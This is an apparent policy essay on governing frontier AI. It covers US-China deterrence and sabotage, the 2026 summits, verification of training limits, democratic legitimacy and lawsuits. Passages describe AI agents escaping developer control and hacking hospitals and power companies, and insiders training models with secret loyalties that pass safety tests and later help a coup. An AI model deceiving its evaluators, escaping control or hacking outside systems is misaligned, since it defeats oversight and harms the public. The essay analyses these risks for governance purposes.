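Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also think a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China, but they rely more on threats than on trust to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage the AI project of any country that tries to use AI to dominate the world. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already exists.

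A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage it, for example by getting an insider to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack the computers that control the data centre's cooling or power, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A government could try to protect its data centre by building it deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long. Rivals would also have years to interfere with construction.

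They don't expect the standoff to stay stable without work. In their view, countries should make clear which projects would provoke which response, put large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Countries should also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running chatbots.

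Barnett and Scher point out that this deterrence is stable only if each country can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. A central project at one large site is easy to find, but private development is harder to monitor because the same data centre may train a frontier model one month and serve customers the next. A breakthrough in training methods might not be visible from outside at all.

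Good security also weakens deterrence, because an isolated network and strict staff vetting protect the training run from sabotage as well as the weights from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if secret sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, deterrence will depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that wants both SL5 security and a stable standoff would have to reassure rivals some other way, such as through inspections.

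Secret sabotage also won't deter a government that blames its failures on faulty chips. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which provides cover for sabotage. A government may also mistake a real chip fault for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, or that either country would risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Many politicians still consider superintelligence science fiction. But leaders have risked nuclear war before, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Deterrence may therefore be weakest early on, when a limited response would be safest, and strongest in a crisis, when leaders have the least time to think.

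### When fear of a rival weakens the rules

Competition can also affect companies that no government directs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop safety rules because they fear that the rules will make them lose the race. Each country then points to the others' lack of rules, and all of them end up less safe. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual US states. Supporters of the ban, which never became law, warned that the country might otherwise lose to China.

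Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that sacrificing safety rules for speed fails even as a security policy, because the lead it produces doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Those figures are now old, and benchmark scores don't measure how many months apart two countries are, but they suggest that a brief advantage isn't worth a permanent loss of safety rules.

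Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation because companies invest more when they know the rules. This argument is less convincing for a strict licence that makes developers wait before using each new model internally.

Events in 2026 fit Abiri's argument only partly. Trump continued to oppose binding federal legislation, citing the need to stay ahead. But Congress was considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI, which in 2025 had warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", was proposing limits on its own work, and China kept its registration rules.

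Fear of China seems to weaken some rules more than others. It makes politicians less willing to delay a release for safety tests but more willing to demand protection against Chinese spies. A security mandate is therefore likely to survive intense competition, while other limits on private developers are more likely to be weakened. In a state-led project, competition would put pressure on internal safety rules, and the public might never learn that officials had relaxed them.

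### What Beijing could see

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) argue that a race carries three risks for the United States: China might win, the two countries might go to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They don't think China is visibly racing to superintelligence yet, and they blame American companies and officials for much of the story that it is. They worry that repeating this story could make it true. The United States hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either, since it allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

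Part of their evidence is that China lacks the secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. That was becoming less true as they published. By October Beijing had restricted travel by leading AI staff and proposed export controls on large language models. These measures could be preparation for a race, or equally a defence against foreign recruitment and American pressure.

There is little public evidence of how Beijing interpreted Washington's close ties with AI developers. The best clue is that Chinese officials were reportedly alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos. This shows that a privately developed model can alarm them, although a state-led project would probably have alarmed them more.

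Chinese commentary paid more attention to American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. State media have reasons to make China look strong, so this is weak evidence of what officials believed in private, but it suggests that Beijing could present an American offer of restraint as a sign of weakness.

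### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In the view of Fudan University (2026), the first meeting, in Beijing in May, put AI on the agenda for regular talks. At the second, in Washington in September, the countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

The United States and China used different terms when they announced their AI dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, referred to a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026). The difference does no harm by itself, but a treaty that capped superintelligence would need both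 governments to mean the same thing by the word.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a military attack, and a quick call could clear up what had happened. However, Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

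Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could make both countries safer without either giving up any lead it has. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research for the same reason, and note that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Some tests are harder to share because they reveal what the testers know. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid, for example, shows which attacks they know about.

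The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Washington had tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarized the leaders' differences.

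The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a foreign inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision or just approved what the software suggested.

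None of these agreements limited what either country could train, and it is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round separately from the summit. Still, the two governments agreed to warn each other about accidents while they were in a dispute over chips, which weakens the claim that competition makes any cooperation impossible. They did so while private companies were doing most of the frontier work in both countries. That is mild evidence that diplomacy doesn't require a state-led project, though warning a rival about an accident requires a country to give up far less than slowing down does.

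### What inspectors would need to see

An agreement to limit training would require more trust than the September deals, and therefore more checking. The main difficulty, which Katzke and Futerman take from research on arms control, is that inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily distinguish the forbidden military technology from similar civilian technology, and when the forbidden technology isn't spread throughout the economy.

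AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project could pass them, because it would need the very largest data centres and those are visible from space. Inspectors could add information from whistleblowers, independent auditors and devices on the chips. Suppose satellites and these three other methods each have a 50 percent chance of catching a secret training run, and their failures are unrelated:

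1 − 0.5^4 = 94%

These numbers are invented, and one good trick might defeat several methods at once. The calculation only shows why weak methods can work well together. In a trust dilemma, the methods don't have to be perfect, because neither country wants to cheat unless it expects the other to.

The plan becomes harder to carry out if developers learn to train one model across many small sites, or to do the same work with far fewer chips. Because training methods keep improving, negotiators would have to regularly lower any limit on computing. Large American data centres also serve ordinary customers and sometimes the military. Katzke and Futerman suggest training the most advanced models away from the computers that run military AI, which would let inspectors visit one site without learning about the other.

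Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that could examine a data centre's code and report only whether it was breaking the rules. This would reveal less than a human visit, and could avoid giving a rival the knowledge about capabilities that makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But both countries would have to trust the inspecting AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the idea as speculative.

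Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting the race may be enough to deter cheating, but Hendrycks and colleagues think countries will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Monitoring alone might work if the payoffs really form a trust dilemma, but if one government thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring will only warn the other side that the agreement has failed.

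### Who could keep a promise

Under self-governance, a president could promise China very little about training, because American companies would be free to ignore the promise. The companies could agree on limits among themselves, but their agreement wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. With a security mandate, the government would at least know where the most important models were, and inspectors would gain some experience of visiting the sites that hold them. Self-governance also looks less threatening than a national project, provided the companies' military work stays limited.

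In a state-led project, the government could stop a training run with a single order, and foreign inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. If two rival countries both wanted to stop, state-led projects would let them do it most quickly. But the same leaders could restart the runs just as quickly. Inspectors would also need information that was mixed with military secrets they weren't allowed to see. And a government that had founded its project to beat China would have trouble convincing China that it had given up that aim.

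A joint project could reduce enmity between rivals by giving each a share of the result. In the racing model, reducing enmity is as useful as reducing the number of teams. The project would reduce China's enmity only if China were a member. China might see an alliance of the United States and its friends as a larger and better-funded national project, whatever its members intended.

Under a hybrid, a state has the best chance of making a promise that another country could check, if its powers cover training as well as release. Its regulator would already have a legal definition of the models covered, records of who was training them, and the power to penalize a company that broke an agreed limit. Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would check the national regulators, so Chinese inspectors wouldn't need access to American weights. The SAFE AI Act's proposed limit on the growth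 of capabilities could be the American half of such a deal. China would need new powers too, since its own reviews exempt models that a company uses only internally.

The hybrid mainly helps states keep an agreement, and it can't supply the political will to make one. The United States had no such regulator in December 2026, which weakened even the modest incident channel. American officials could warn Beijing about an escaped agent only if they knew about it, and they still relied largely on the developer to tell them.

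## Which arrangement has the best claim to legitimate authority

An agreement with China would last longer if Americans accepted the authority of whoever made it. A decision-maker has legitimacy when people have good reason to accept its authority, even when they dislike a decision. Someone who loses a lawsuit may think the judge was wrong and still pay, because the court heard both sides and allowed an appeal. Whoever governs frontier AI will often have to make decisions based on ambiguous evidence, so many people will think those decisions are wrong.

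### Three tests

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into two parts, which correspond to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, argues that authority needs a justification when it goes against the preferences or interests of the people it affects. Rulers can appeal to what those people collectively want, or to interests they all share. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third part in 2013, which concerns how officials reach their decisions. Both were writing mainly about European integration, but their ideas suggest three tests for AI:

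- **Say:** do the people a decision affects have a say in it, at least through representatives they can remove?
- **Procedure:** do decision-makers follow rules that outsiders can see, and can someone who objects challenge the decision?
- **Results:** do the decisions work, and do they serve the public?

Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy (people have a say), throughput legitimacy (the procedure is good) and output legitimacy (the results are good). Schmidt argues that input and output can partly make up for each other, but that good procedure can't make up for a failure in either. Bad procedure, however, damages both. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, gives the example of the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, a scandal that overshadowed its achievements.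 An AI regulator that let a political donor's company skip a test would have the same problem, even if the company's model turned out to be safe.

The table applies the tests to a typical version of each arrangement. The hybrid has two rows because a state veto under a published law is very different from informal influence, such as an official's phone call.

| Arrangement | Say | Procedure | Results |
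|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance under a security mandate | Shareholders elect the board; the public influences only the security standard and general law | Mostly private; courts can hear complaints afterwards | Useful products quickly, but outsiders carry much of the risk |
| State-led development | Voters choose the government but may know little about the project | A clear chain of command, mostly secret | Could put safety before profit; very bad if leaders abuse it |
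| Hybrid under a published law | The legislature writes the rules | Known standards, written reasons and an appeal | An outside check on developers, if the testers are good |
| Hybrid by informal pressure | Voters choose the president, but nobody votes on the rules | No published standard and no clear appeal | May stop a dangerous release; favouritism is hard to detect |
| Joint project of several countries | Several publics, through their governments | Treaty rules and votes, partly secret | Wider sharing of benefits, if the project starts in time |

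### What entitles a company to impose risks

AI companies can harm people who haven't bought their products, such as a hospital patient whose treatment stops because an escaped model has broken into the hospital's network. Executives can tell customers that they don't rule anyone because nobody has to buy their product, but that argument doesn't answer the patient.

People do impose risks on strangers all the time. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, and nobody asks the pedestrian's permission. But the risk from one driver is small, most people benefit from road transport, legislatures set the speed limits, and drivers must usually carry insurance. Developers can fairly claim that many people who never use a model will benefit from it, for example through new medicines. The size of the risk is a bigger problem for them. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a 1 in 10,000 yearly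 chance of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on members of the public. The senior Anthropic researcher whom Ackerman cited put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Spread evenly over the decade, 10 percent is:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year, and 1.05% ÷ 0.01% = 105

That is about a hundred times the British limit. The estimate is one person's guess for the whole industry, and many researchers would put it far lower, but it would have to be about a hundred times lower just to meet the limit.

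Markets don't do much about this. Customers can leave a company whose products fail them, but the risk that its next model will harm somebody else gives them little reason to leave.

A company's board could represent outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. However, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, which excludes outsiders such as hospital patients. A board also can't always exercise its formal power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which answered to a nonprofit mission and not to investors, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

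### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Outsiders can also go to court. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint relies heavily on the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits also argue that no other industry may "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

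The groups are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
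- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to public health or to people's use of their property.

The claims about hacking and escape look the most promising, because such incidents have happened and courts are used to ordering companies to stop a known harm. A ban on developing AGI is much more ambitious, because it would require one state judge to set technology policy for the whole country on the basis of a predicted danger. California courts can decline unfair-competition claims that would require them to decide complex economic policy. The groups must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That argument has some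 support, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

By 13 November no court had ruled on the claims. Even if the groups lose, the case may give outsiders information that they otherwise wouldn't get under self-governance. If it gets past the early stages, the companies might have to hand over internal documents, and a judge would have to explain the decision in writing. But a judge hears only from the parties, and people who would lose from a halt, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, have no obvious place in the case.

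State governments have a better claim to speak for the public, at least within their own borders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Their requests include an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI told Florida that policies should apply to the whole industry, which is reasonable, but a court can bind only the companies in the case before it.

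Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, describes another lawsuit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. One court could therefore order a developer to stop while another penalizes it for slowing down together with its competitors. A legislature could resolve that conflict far more easily than the courts.

### Can elections justify a secret programme?

A government that runs its own project can say that voters chose it and can remove it. But voters can judge only what they know about. Americans re-elected President Roosevelt in 1944 without knowing that his government was building an atomic bomb, so the election isn't evidence that they approved of the project, though most of them might well have.

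Elections are also slow compared with AI development. U.S. presidents serve four-year terms, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Voters can usually reverse a bad policy at the next election, but they may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous superintelligence.

Supporters can reply that democracies already run secret intelligence agencies. Congress could openly decide whether the AI project should exist, what it may spend and what it must never do, and keep only the technical details secret. Committees with security clearances would check those details. This is a good answer if the committees learn the truth and can act on it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. The senator who asked knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but couldn't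 say so in public. Voters found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

A state-led project would have a fair claim to authority if a public law set its purpose and limits and inspectors could report violations to the whole of Congress. It would have a very weak claim if it rested on an order that the president signed in secret.

### How a few people could seize power

A more serious objection is that a government with the only superintelligence might stop needing voters. In a Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson describe how merging the Western projects would concentrate power. The merger would remove the competitors who have the skill to recognize misconduct and a reason to expose it. People outside the project would probably get worse AI, because no rival would force the project to sell its best models. The merger would also bring the project closer to the president, who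 can pay close attention to one project but not to five.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar developed the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers and officials to help, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Insiders at an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, pass its safety tests and act for them later, perhaps after an army had started using it. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until nobody could stop them.

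Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who must join a plot has an 80 percent chance of keeping quiet and that they decide independently. With 20 people, and then with three, the chance that nobody exposes the plot is:

0.8^20 ≈ 1%, and 0.8^3 ≈ 51%

The plotters in the smaller group don't have to be any more loyal. They just need fewer helpers.

Forethought's paper proposes that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the head of the project, and that independent auditors look for secret loyalties. It also recommends that several bodies have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has exclusive control of them, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Hadshar and Davidson's earlier note would also bar a central project from activities such as political lobbying and investing in media companies.

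They doubt that such rules would hold, because a project that was already extremely powerful could ignore them. Competition is harder to ignore, because a company that keeps its best model to itself will lose customers to one that doesn't. A central project shares its models only as long as its leaders choose to.

Private development carries a similar danger. Nobody elected the chief executives, one of them could also plant a secret loyalty, and four companies have more potential plotters than one project. But each plotter would control less, and a competitor might notice the plot. That protection would disappear if one company used AI to improve its own AI and left the others far behind. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading company to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective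 computing power. The extra copies of the weights would make a security mandate harder to meet.

Someone also has to decide what a model should refuse. The Pentagon would presumably object to a supplier's own definition of a coup, as it objected to Anthropic's limits on military use, so Congress would probably have to write the definition.

### Who answers for an informal decision

In a hybrid, it can be hard to tell who made a decision. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June, the company could attribute the delay to a request from officials, who could reply that the company had agreed to it. Customers who lost business because of the delay had no obvious official decision to challenge, and voters who disliked the policy had no published rule to ask their representatives to change.

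In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes checking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can find out which models the government reviews, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how to contest a decision, and what the public will learn. Because the American framework was unpublished, outsiders could not fully answer any of these questions. About 100 organizations had early access, but the criteria for choosing them were secret. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

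De Mooy thinks officials could publish even the threshold. For decades, export rules have stated which encryption key lengths and computer speeds require a licence, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison isn't perfect, because hacking skill is harder to quantify than key length.

Informal systems also make it easier for outsiders to influence decisions without anyone knowing. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Commerce Department apparently acted against Fable 5 after another company warned of a loophole in the model's restrictions. The warning may have been correct, but a formal procedure would have put it on record and given Anthropic a chance to respond. The center also cites reports that David Sacks, who had left as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to postpone the executive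 order in May. He dropped his opposition once the order shortened the review period.

The developers' cooperation doesn't prove that the system is fair. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. The article argues that large companies may prefer an informal system because they can get a meeting at the White House when their smaller competitors can't, and because they can use the government's authority to support decisions that suit them.

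Courts sometimes treat government pressure as compulsion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. An AI developer could try a similar argument if courts treat its model as speech, but it would have to be willing to sue a government that is also its customer.

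Publishing the rules is not enough to make an authority legitimate. China publishes the pass rates for its chatbot reviews, but a rejected applicant cannot appeal to an independent court.

A hybrid under a public law has the best claim to authority of any arrangement within a single country, because elected representatives would write its standards, developers could appeal its decisions, and voters could see whom to blame. The American review system of 2026 had the powers of a hybrid but few of the features that would justify them.

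### People in other countries

About 96 percent of humanity can't vote in American elections. A model that can hack a hospital in Ohio can also hack one in Kenya, but Kenyans have no say in whether an American company trains it. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, describes two ways to give a diverse people a say: seeking the widest possible agreement among those affected, or letting a majority of the members decide. An American election is a majority decision by Americans, so on Scharpf's account it gives Kenyans no reason to accept the result.

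Some political theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, though taken literally this would give the whole world a vote on American interest rates. A more modest version is that people who face serious harm are owed a hearing, an explanation and some protection. It is hard to see how a government could deny people these when a technology's own developers say it might kill everyone.

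Foreigners get some influence through their own governments. European law applies to American models sold in Europe, and the EU's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organizations, according to a Euronews report summarized by Bot Mutiny. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. A small, poor country has no such leverage, because a developer can stop selling there. Bostrom's plan would let that country's citizens buy shares, but their influence would depend on their wealth.

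A national project has the weakest claim to authority over foreigners, who could only protest or threaten it. A joint project has a stronger claim, and Belfield ranks an allied one first for legitimacy. But the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI together have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of humanity. If China joined, the share would be about 26 percent, though its government would not necessarily vote the way Chinese citizens want.

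### What the polls measure

A pollster surveyed Americans in September 2026 and published the results in October as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About 8 in 10 respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

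These answers don't support any one arrangement over the others. Altman, Aschenbrenner and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would all say they want human control. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want licensing, public ownership or a complete halt. The figures are evidence against the idea that the public is demanding a race with China. But the question about control didn't mention any trade-offs, and people might answer differently if keeping control meant waiting longer for new medicines.

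The same poll poses a problem for supporters of a state-led project. Most respondents wanted the government to keep AI under control, but 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue, and few thought either party had an advantage on it. Some of that disapproval is surely partisan, but the results still suggest that many Americans want government control in principle without trusting the people who would exercise it.

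Public support isn't the same as legitimacy. Schmidt distinguishes theories of what makes authority legitimate from studies of whether people believe it is legitimate, and polls measure only that belief. Judge Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and the punishment would still have been unlawful if 90 percent of Americans had supported it. A court ruling can also deserve obedience even if it is unpopular.

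Beliefs also change with events. Average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, according to *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014). During those years the Lisbon Treaty gave the EU's elected Parliament more power, which should have improved the EU's score on the say test. The financial crisis evidently mattered more to people, and some of the lost trust may have been a fair judgement of how European leaders handled it. An AI regulator's popularity could likewise collapse after one accident, or rise during a year without accidents even if the regulator did nothing.

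Polls are still useful evidence of whether a government is listening. When 64 percent of people think a technology is moving too fast and the government lets its developers police themselves, the government owes the public at least an explanation. In November 2026 Democrats who stressed the need to regulate AI won back control of Congress. If the new Congress passes a law after an open debate, a developer who thinks the public is wrong about AI will still have a good reason to obey it.
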